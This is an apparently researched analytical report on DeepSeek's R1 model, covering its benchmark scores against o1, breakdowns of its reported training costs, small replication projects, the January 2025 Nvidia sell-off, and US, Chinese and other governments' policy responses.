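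DeepSeek also described two approaches that failed, so developers who follow its work can skip them. One was to reward individual steps of reasoning, but it is hard to define a step or to tell whether one is right. The other was to search through possible continuations of a text, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo does with moves in Go, but there are far too many continuations to search.

### R1 beside o1

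| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
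| SimpleQA (facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek reported these figures, taking o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so the two columns may reflect slightly different test conditions. The differences on mathematics and competitive programming are too small to matter. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so 0.6 points is less than a fifth of a question. o1 was clearly better at recalling facts, answering science questions and editing code.

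Contest problems from 2024 might have leaked into the training data, though DeepSeek had filtered out matching passages. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after R1's training. R1 scored 75% on it and o1 scored 80%, so R1's ability was real but perhaps a little lower than the 2024 figures suggest. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on blind comparisons by users.

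R1 had matched o1, but o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. Patel and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had already shown much better results for its successor, o3. They also thought that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month before R1 at a lower price, was about as good as R1. Like Amodei, they attributed DeepSeek's speed to the novelty of reasoning models and expected catching up to become harder.

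### The smaller models

DeepSeek published six smaller models along with R1. It made them by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%.

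DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without learning from a larger one. It gave the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about as many as R1-Zero had received, but the model reached only 47.0%. For a small developer, imitating R1 was cheaper and produced a better model than repeating its training. Somebody still had to train the large model first, and DeepSeek thought that surpassing it would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

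### Where $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the chip-hours used and estimates their cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
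| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek reported the number of hours, but the dollar figure depends on an hourly rental price that it chose. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per hour that Denain and Wu use, the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid this rent.

Outsiders cannot inspect DeepSeek's records, but they can check whether so few hours would have been enough. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes roughly four more. Pre-training therefore needed about

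$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Dividing by the reported time gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2{,}664{,}000 \times 3600} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations per second}$$

The H800's peak is about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so V3's training ran at about 34% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Denain and Wu consider 15 to 35% normal, so the claim is plausible and, by the 8-bit standard, does not require exceptional efficiency. The hours also match the reported duration, since 2,048 chips would complete the pre-training in 54 days and DeepSeek reported just under two months. These calculations cannot confirm the number of tokens or the chips DeepSeek said it used. But anyone can count the parameters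 in the published weights, so a secret run that used several times as much computation would have to involve several times as many tokens.

The number of active parameters explains most of the difference in training cost between V3 and the largest American open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, quotes estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $170 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $79 million for GPT-4. By this estimate, Llama cost 30 times as much as V3. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. The remaining factor of about three comes from everything else, including the amount of data, the efficiency of the chips and the assumed price per chip-hour.

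DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also omits the cost of developing an early R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3 to improve its reasoning. The $10,000 for the last stage covers the use of those outputs.

### The $294,000 for R1

The first version of the R1 paper gave no cost. Patel and colleagues called the omission "not an accident" and suspected the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than people believed. DeepSeek published the cost in September 2025, in the supplement to the Nature paper.

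| Item | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

More than two thirds of the total was spent on R1-Zero, a separate model that supplied R1 with its first examples, and part of the rest paid for data. The total excludes V3, the earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, the two failed approaches and the six small models. Taboga and many others are therefore inaccurate in describing it as the cost of R1's reinforcement-learning stage.

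The reported hours are consistent with the rest of the paper. DeepSeek used 512 chips, a quarter of the V3 cluster, for 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of its 10,400 steps, for a total of 5.3 million, or one answer per chip every 68 seconds. If the table is accurate, Patel and colleagues were wrong about what it would show, at least for the final runs. They may still have been right that the earlier experiments took far more chip time.

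Including V3, the final training runs for R1 cost $5.87 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading said DeepSeek had made the model "for $300,000". That is true only for a developer who already has V3-Base. DeepSeek has published the V3-Base weights, so $294,000 is a fair estimate of what a later developer would spend on computing to repeat the training that turned V3-Base into R1, which was 5% of the total cost.

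### What the $1.6 billion counts

Eleven days after R1's release, Patel and colleagues estimated DeepSeek's total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, almost 300 times the figure for V3, and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. They gave no period for either sum. The $1.6 billion covers servers the company had accumulated over time, so it is neither an annual budget nor the price of a model.

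Patel and colleagues based the estimate on their belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that had founded and financed it. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale. The two companies used their chips for trading, serving customers, research, and training. Patel and colleagues did not try to work out how much of the hardware to attribute to V3 or R1.

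Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* took the $1.6 billion as a finding that undermined DeepSeek's claims of low cost. In fact both figures can be right. The estimate implies about $32,000 per chip, including its share of the server, so the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $65 million to buy. V3 occupied them for eight weeks. With the depreciation formula that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4, the loss in value over that time is

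$$\$32{,}000 \times \frac{2{,}788{,}000}{8760} \times 0.32 \approx \$3.3 \text{ million}$$

Adding electricity, buildings and the owner's profit would bring this close to the $5.6 million in rent. The calculation is rough because the 50,000 chips were of several kinds with different prices, but it shows that the small figure follows from the large one, since V3's training used less than 1% of what 50,000 chips can do in a year.

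Nobody has published what it cost DeepSeek to develop V3 and R1, including experiments and staff. If final runs made up a tenth to a quarter of its research computing, as they did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, that computing was worth about $25 million to $60 million at rental prices. Patel and colleagues put the staff at around 150. At $100,000 to $200,000 each, Epoch AI's range for junior researchers at DeepSeek, they would cost $15 million to $30 million a year. Some earned much more, with reported offers of over $1.3 million. A total of $40 million to $100 million seems a reasonable guess, but the share of DeepSeek's computing that went to final runs could be quite different.

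| Question | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to turn V3-Base into R1, knowing the recipe? | $0.29 million | DeepSeek's hours at $2 |
| What would it cost to rent the chips for all the final runs? | $5.9 million | DeepSeek's hours at $2 |
| What did it cost to develop both models? | Perhaps $40–100 million | Rough estimate from other companies' shares and pay |
| What would it cost to buy a cluster like V3's? | About $65 million | Patel and colleagues' average cost per chip |
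| What had DeepSeek spent on servers for all purposes? | $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

The replication cost that matters for scenarios falls somewhere in the range given by the first three rows, depending on how much of DeepSeek's knowledge the replicating developer has. The last two rows are the relevant ones for a government that wants to know whether export controls can stop a Chinese company from training such a model.

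Comparing figures from different rows can support opposite conclusions about DeepSeek's efficiency. OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024 is about 900 times the cost of V3's final run, which makes DeepSeek look efficient. DeepSeek's $1.6 billion is 20 times the AI Index estimate for GPT-4's training, which makes it look wasteful. When only final runs are compared, GPT-4 cost 14 times as much as V3, but part of that gap is the ordinary fall in costs over time, as Amodei argued. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar age to V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Patel and colleagues. That is several times V3's cost, and part of the difference reflects the lower hourly price of DeepSeek's computing.

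The dollar figures also leave out the team's experience, which a follower cannot rent. Johnston and Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), counted 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers, and 31 credited on all seven main papers published up to April 2026.

### The small replications

Within weeks of R1's release, several groups announced that they had reproduced reasoning models for amounts ranging from tens to thousands of dollars. Their results were real, but they had started from models that others had trained.

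TinyZero came closest to R1-Zero's method. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen base model with 3 billion parameters, without a teacher model. The model played a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and it learned to try combinations and check them for less than $30 in computing. In tests of smaller versions, this behaviour appeared at about 1.5 billion parameters but not below. The group trained and tested the model on narrow arithmetic tasks, so the result shows that the mechanism is cheap to demonstrate but provides little evidence about the cost of a model like R1.

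The Hong Kong group went further with 8,000 mathematics problems. Besides the AIME result, its model's score on MATH, a broader set of competition problems, rose from 52.4% to 77.2%, according to Mercer and colleagues. The group started with a Qwen model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics.

Other projects trained a model on reasoning written by another model. Sky-T1, also from Berkeley, appeared ten days before R1, so it replicated the idea of a reasoning model rather than DeepSeek's recipe. Its developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 solutions written by QwQ, Alibaba's early reasoning model. A group led from Stanford University built s1 from the same Qwen model using only 1,000 examples, selected from 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had written the reasoning in them. Adding the word "Wait" when the finished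 model was about to stop made it think longer and raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

DeepScaleR combined the two methods by applying reinforcement learning to the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, using about 40,000 problems. Training began with short answers and raised the length limit in steps, because long answers use most of the compute. It took 3,800 hours on A100 chips. DeepScaleR estimated that copying DeepSeek's settings directly would have taken at least 70,000 hours, even for such a small model.

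| Project | Starting model | Source of the reasoning | Reported computing | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Own trial and error | Under $30 | Number game only |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | QwQ | Under $450 | 43% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Gemini Flash Thinking | 7 H100-hours, about $20 | 57% |
| DeepScaleR | R1's distilled model, 1.5 billion | R1, then trial and error | About $4,500 | 43%, up from 29% |

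None of them reached R1's 79.8%, and the three with AIME scores all depended on a reasoning model that a large company had trained. The prices cover only the final training run, as DeepSeek's did. s1's price also leaves out the cost of using Gemini to write the 59,000 solutions from which the group chose.

With Open-R1, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not published. It planned to reproduce the distilled models first, using data generated by R1, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the whole sequence of training stages. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough to work without OpenAI's outputs, though he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used none.

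The base model was the most expensive thing these projects did not have to pay for. Alibaba had paid to train it, and the developers of Sky-T1 and s1 could download it for free. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the same rule of six operations per parameter and token gives about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3's pre-training. That much computing would cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's efficiency and price.

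## How markets and governments reacted

Investors had to judge R1 before anyone had worked out what the $5.6 million covered. They did almost nothing for a week, but on Monday 27 January 2025 their selling cut Nvidia's market value by $593 billion. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025) reported for Reuters in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* that this was the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Nvidia also held the previous record, which was less than half as large.

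### From release to sell-off

*DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, a Surface Area newsletter article from the day after the crash, complains that investors and journalists had missed the story for a week. The table combines its account with other reports.

| Date in January 2025 | Events |
|---|---|
| Monday 20 | DeepSeek releases R1. US stock markets are closed for a public holiday. TechCrunch, VentureBeat and a few other outlets cover the release. |
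| Wednesday 22 | AI shares rally on President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for AI infrastructure. Joe Weisenthal of Bloomberg asks on X whether R1 changes how anyone values AI companies. |
| Thursday 23 | The New York Times publishes an article on DeepSeek. |
| Friday 24 | US shares slip after the week's gains. R1 ties for first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking. |
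| Sunday 26 | The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Many people on X expect Nvidia's shares to fall the next day. |
| Monday 27 | DeepSeek's app has overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. AI shares crash. |

Markets took a month to react to the claim about cost, since DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure with V3 on 26 December. R1 made the figure matter by showing that a cheap base model could be turned into a rival to o1. Investors also had some reason to wait for confirmation, because developers often report flattering test results for their own models. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, notes that prices moved only after outside analyses and the first data on adoption had circulated. Investors could check the app's ranking without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

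*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. But its researchers took that date from the app ranking, the fall in share prices and the press coverage, so the study does not independently confirm the delay.

### What fell and what did not

Taboga's figures for 24 to 27 January compare Friday's closing prices with Monday's, so they cover only one day of trading and leave out Friday's losses.

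| Company or index | Business | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | −29.9% | Carew and colleagues |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% | Carew and colleagues |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% | Carew and colleagues |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% | Taboga |
| SOX index | Semiconductor companies | −9.1% | Taboga |
| Alphabet | Search, cloud and AI models | −4.2% | Taboga |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud, OpenAI's backer | −2.1% | Taboga |
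| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −1.5% | Taboga |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | +0.2% | Taboga |
| Meta | Social media and open AI models | +1.9% | Taboga |

Chip, power and infrastructure companies that depended on AI spending lost over $1 trillion between them, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). But PBS's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut* reports that most US stocks rose that day, and Morningstar's *AI stock rout* reports that Apple gained 3.3%.

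This pattern suggests that investors worried more about demand for chips than about American leadership in AI models. Meta's shares rose even though R1 had just outclassed its open models, the best-known American ones. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so it stood to gain if AI became cheaper to build. The evidence is incomplete, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a cheap rival, were not publicly traded.

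Nvidia's shares could have fallen 17% without investors expecting its business to collapse. If a share price reflects expected future profits, a one-in-three chance that profits will be half as large as previously expected is enough to lower it by a sixth. Nvidia was especially sensitive to such doubts because, after two years of steep rises, its shares had reached 56 times its annual earnings, a price that makes sense only if profits grow a great deal.

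### Cheap training and the demand for chips

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that if DeepSeek really had found a better method, the world might need fewer chips, fewer large data centres and less new electricity generation. An analyst in Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) said the whole supply chain depended on the spending of a handful of large technology companies, so a change of plan by a few of them would affect all their suppliers.

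The argument was that DeepSeek had trained a model of o1's class with few chips, that other developers could do the same, and that they would therefore buy fewer chips than they had planned. The first claim was roughly right for the final training run, though some coverage overstated it. McKenna (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, that DeepSeek had developed its new model for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of o1's reported development cost. That sum covered only V3's final training run and excluded the experiments behind it.

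The third step is the weak one because it treats demand for AI as fixed. Several analysts said on the day that investors had overreacted, though some gave poor reasons. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which held almost a million Nvidia shares, told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers and so did not compete with data-centre chips. But the full R1 needs data-centre hardware, even though people were using it through an app on their phones.

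Taboga warns against treating any of the price changes as the effect of R1. He did not subtract what the shares would have done anyway, companies were reporting quarterly earnings at the time, and the choice of dates depended partly on judgement. Other news may have pushed prices up or down, so R1's effect could have been larger or smaller than the total change. He finds some support for the cost explanation in a later case. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 at prices much closer to those of the leading models, Nvidia fell by only 4.6%, and rival Chinese laboratories had the largest losses.

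### The Jevons argument

The usual reply to the investors' inference is that greater efficiency can increase total use, as it did with coal. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power was worth using for more purposes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI in a post on X on the eve of the sell-off. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argued that cheaper training would lead to more projects and raise long-run demand for chips.

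Whether it does depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose that a piece of AI work comes to need only 1/*k* of the computing it used to, and that its price falls in proportion. If the elasticity of demand is *ε*, the amount of work that people buy grows by a factor of *k^ε*, and the total computing used changes by a factor of

$$\frac{k^{\varepsilon}}{k} = k^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

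With a tenfold gain in efficiency and a demand elasticity of 1.5, total computing roughly triples. With an elasticity of 0.5 it falls by about two thirds, and at exactly 1 it stays the same. Jevons's result therefore holds only when the elasticity is above 1. Household purchases of refrigerators, for example, did not rise in proportion to their efficiency. The elasticity for computing depends on how customers behave, which no model release can establish.

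Rhodium Group gave a different reason to expect strong demand. It thought that frontier developers would adopt DeepSeek's techniques but keep their computing budgets, and so build more powerful models. Pilz and colleagues had described this performance effect in 2023. Rhodium's reasoning depends on developers continuing to compete for the best model and investors continuing to fund them, rather than on customers responding to lower prices.

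Nvidia's sales kept growing after R1's release. Its quarterly revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and, according to Nvidia, $81.6 billion a year later. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue reached $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year before. Gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% over that year, so higher margins explain very little of the growth. Chinese customers also explain little of it, since by spring 2026 the company's forecast assumed no revenue from selling them data-centre computing.

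The prediction that cheap training would mean fewer chips was wrong, at least for these two years. The Jevons argument, that cheap training *caused* the growth, is much harder to show. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models, grew about 110-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. But some of that is OpenRouter's own growth as a business, and some comes from new kinds of products, such as reasoning models and agents, that use many more tokens per task. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* treats R1 as one data point in an industry-wide fall in costs and identifies no change in investment trends because of it. If that is right, R1 was not a major cause of either the fear of lower chip demand or the boom that followed.

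Nvidia's accounts may also need checking. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) cites a New York Times report that US securities regulators have opened an inquiry into them, which is still at an early stage. But the buyers' figures are broadly consistent with Nvidia's. Tufts University cites a JPMorgan estimate that the largest US cloud companies spent roughly $340 billion on AI in 2025.

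Nvidia's sales have grown, but its valuation remains uncertain. In early November 2026 its shares fell by 9.26% in a day, the steepest fall since January 2025, which left them lower than at the start of the year (Sen, 2026, *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*). Growing chip sales also don't resolve Rhodium Group's doubt about whether the companies that buy the chips can earn their money back once others copy their models.

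### US policy

On the day of the crash, Trump called DeepSeek a "wakeup call" for American industry and said it could be a positive development. Over the next six months, his administration and Congress took many actions that commentators linked to R1, but the official texts support the link in only some cases.

| US action in 2025 | Date | Is DeepSeek named? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
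| Bans on government devices | From late January | Yes | Security of data |
| House select committee's report | 16 April | Yes, as its subject | Espionage, theft and evasion of export controls |
| Licences required for H20 chips | April | Not in Nvidia's notice to investors | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Framework | 13 May | No | Burden on companies and harm to diplomacy |
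| Permission to resume H20 sales | July | No published rule | Trade talks, and keeping Chinese developers on American chips |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July | No | American leadership in AI |

The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January, before the crash, not to use DeepSeek at all. Texas banned the app from state devices a week later, New York and Virginia followed in February, and members of Congress introduced a bill to do the same for federal agencies. All of them were mainly worried about a Chinese company holding Americans' data, a concern that would have applied equally if R1 had been expensive and mediocre. It applies much more to the app than to the model, because someone who runs the downloaded weights on an American computer sends nothing to China. Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud by 29 January.

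The most detailed official response was *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a bipartisan report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending users' data to China and censoring answers. This censorship can persist in downloaded copies of the model. The committee also considered it "highly likely" that the company had unlawfully distilled American models. The report's summary opens with an unnamed American AI executive's remark that some people in the industry claim an 18-month lead over China when the truth is closer to three months. That estimate is one person's opinion, not a committee finding.

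The committee also reported that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. This total does not show how many chips DeepSeek obtained illegally, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and the H20 until the week of the report. In the press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), the committee's leaders demanded answers from Nvidia.

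Its main recommendation was to widen export controls and enforce them better. The CSIS commentary had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same model. It argued that controls cannot stop innovation, so the United States should replace blanket restrictions with targeted ones. The disagreement is partly about what the controls were for. R1 showed that they had not stopped a Chinese company from training a model of o1's class. CSIS accepted that they could still limit how many people such a company can serve and how far it can scale up. DeepSeek itself described its chip shortage as a serious obstacle, and in December 2025, according to Tufts University, it cited its smaller amount of training compute as one reason closed models were pulling ahead.

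### The H20 and the Diffusion Framework

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the export controls. It is much slower than the H100 at calculation, but its fast memory makes it well suited to inference, which reasoning models need a lot of. Rhodium Group predicted soon after R1's release that the government would extend its restrictions to such chips, and the government did so in April. NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* puts the potential cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion.

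A link between R1 and the new restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chips is plausible. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, complained that DeepSeek had got around export controls and relied on Nvidia's chips. However, the government told Nvidia the restrictions were needed because H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The law firm Mintz's bulletin *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) covers the restrictions and the committee's findings together because they came out in the same week, which does not show that either led to the other.

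The restriction lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Lutnick publicly defended the reversal by arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, and he and other officials also tied it to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. R1 doesn't explain either decision very well, because if it had shown that Chinese companies could manage with weak chips, that could be used to argue either for banning those chips or for leaving them unrestricted.

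The Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework two days before it was due to take effect, saying that it would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. CSIS had made a similar argument that explicitly cited DeepSeek, warning that countries in the middle tier would build their own industries or turn to China. The department did not mention DeepSeek, so the withdrawal was not an official admission that the American lead was shorter than the Biden administration had thought.

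### Support for open models

America's AI Action Plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models, which it said had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It also proposed giving start-ups and academic researchers better access to computing power. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before the crash, although commentators widely read these proposals as an answer to DeepSeek. The US government already viewed open models fairly favourably. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency under President Biden had advised against restricting them for the time being. The idea of a contest over whose open models the world would use was newer, and R1 is its most likely source.

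The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to evaluate Chinese models. Its first such report, in September, was about DeepSeek. It found that one of the American models it tested cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, so in that comparison DeepSeek no longer had the price advantage that had alarmed investors in January.

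### China and other governments

China's leaders embraced the company quickly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out, and in February he was among the entrepreneurs whom President Xi Jinping received in Beijing. In his annual report to the legislature in March, Li promised support for the wide use of large AI models, without naming any company, and local governments began to install DeepSeek's models in their offices. The attention also brought restrictions, and The Information reported in March that some of DeepSeek's employees could no longer travel abroad freely.

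CSIS suspected the Chinese government of orchestrating the release of R1 and of models from three other Chinese laboratories at about the same time. It offered no evidence beyond the timing, and companies had an ordinary reason to hurry because the Lunar New Year holiday began a week later. The government's attitude to American chips is clearer. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

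Elsewhere, many governments treated DeepSeek as a privacy problem. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said it was not subject to European law.

India reacted the same day with more interest in the model itself. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address the privacy concern, and would develop its own model within the year. He pointed out that DeepSeek had needed only about 2,000 chips and that India had already secured many times that number. India had drawn the same inference as investors, that matching frontier models was cheap, and decided it could afford to try. In April the government chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build the model and promised it 4,096 Nvidia H100s, twice the number of chips used to train V3.

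## How analysts revised their views in the first months

India's government concluded within days of R1's release that matching a frontier model was cheap. Between January and May 2025, analysts argued about whether this was true and, if so, how much of its lead the United States would keep. Most said R1 confirmed what they already believed, so it is hard to tell who changed their mind.

### Latecomers and the price of catching up

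Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, described R1 in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* as the latest case of a pattern he had watched since 2018. Each time OpenAI reached a new level of performance by training at a larger scale, he wrote, others matched it, typically within months and at most within a few years. They usually spent much less, because the recipe was always fairly simple and researchers around the world published tricks that made it cheaper. In his account, a developer needed millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data, plus dozens to hundreds of talented scientists and engineers. He saw no secret ingredient that the United States could protect forever, so he thought the country would not have a monopoly on superhuman AI.

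He accepted the comparison with Sputnik only in a narrow sense. The satellite showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit with a serious effort, but it did not prove that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall.

If followers save money mainly by using published tricks, their savings should shrink when leaders stop publishing, as Aschenbrenner had expected. R1 is evidence against this, since OpenAI had not published o1's method. The LessWrong post *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* quotes a statement by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledging that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But R1 is only one case, and perhaps an easy one, because this kind of training was new and still cheap. Brundage gave no dates or costs for the earlier cases and admitted that some of his claims needed more evidence.

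He also allowed that if automated engineers speed up AI research enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", the country with more computing power might build dramatically better models than its rival. This is a large exception, because such an explosion is central to many scenarios, including *AI 2027*, published that April.

### Amodei's trend, recalculated

Amodei also thought that costs fall for everyone, and used the point to play down R1. He called V3 the real innovation and thought that turning it into R1 had probably been very cheap. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Assuming costs fell fourfold a year, he expected a model as good as Sonnet to be three to four times cheaper by January 2025. He judged V3 to be only about as good as a model trained the same way as Sonnet on half the budget. Combining the fourfold fall with that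 halving, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend.

That calculation allows a full year between the two models. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei compares V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older. If *t* is the delay in years and *q* the allowance for lower quality, the expected saving is

$$s = g^{\,t} \times q$$

With *g* = 4 and *q* = 2, the factor is 4.5 to 6.3 instead of 8. If "a few" means two to four, Sonnet cost $20 million to $40 million, which is 3.6 to 7.2 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

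| Annual fall in cost (*g*) | Expected saving if V3 was as good as Sonnet | Expected saving with Amodei's factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 to 2.5 times | 3.8 to 5.0 times |
| 4 (Amodei) | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 3.8 to 6.8 times | 7.7 to 13.6 times |

By Amodei's figures, V3 was about on trend. It was ahead if V3 was as good as Sonnet, and behind if costs were falling tenfold a year and his twofold allowance for V3's lower quality was right. The result depends heavily on that allowance, which was a guess, although he thought it generous to DeepSeek. Sonnet's exact cost and some of the tests behind his judgement are private, and he runs a company that competes with DeepSeek.

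Comparing V3 with GPT-4 gives a check that does not depend on Anthropic. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and if costs fell fourfold each year, an equally good model should have been 11 times cheaper by then. The AI Index estimate of GPT-4's cost is 14 times V3's cost, and V3 was the better model, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend. Cottier and colleagues' lower estimate for GPT-4, $40 million, is only 7 times V3's cost.

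It is harder to tell whether R1 was on trend because OpenAI has not published what o1 cost. At Amodei's rate, costs fall by a factor of 1.6 in four months, so DeepSeek's $294,000 for the reasoning stage would be on trend if OpenAI had spent about $470,000 on its equivalent. Amodei thought the two companies had worked at a similar scale, which would put R1 slightly behind the trend. However, the trend was measured over years of gradual improvement, so it is a poor guide to a method that was only months old.

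R1's price was well below any trend. DeepSeek charged about a twenty-fifth of o1's price four months after o1's release. Amodei's example of falling prices, a tenfold drop in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Sonnet, is equivalent to about sixfold a year, or less than twofold in four months. Part of the difference was OpenAI's profit. Rhodium Group cites an estimated margin of 50 to 75% on OpenAI's sales to developers. If o1 had the same margin, R1's price was still only a sixth to a twelfth of OpenAI's cost of running o1. Some of the remaining gap must reflect a model that cost less to run, but DeepSeek may also have accepted a lower profit.

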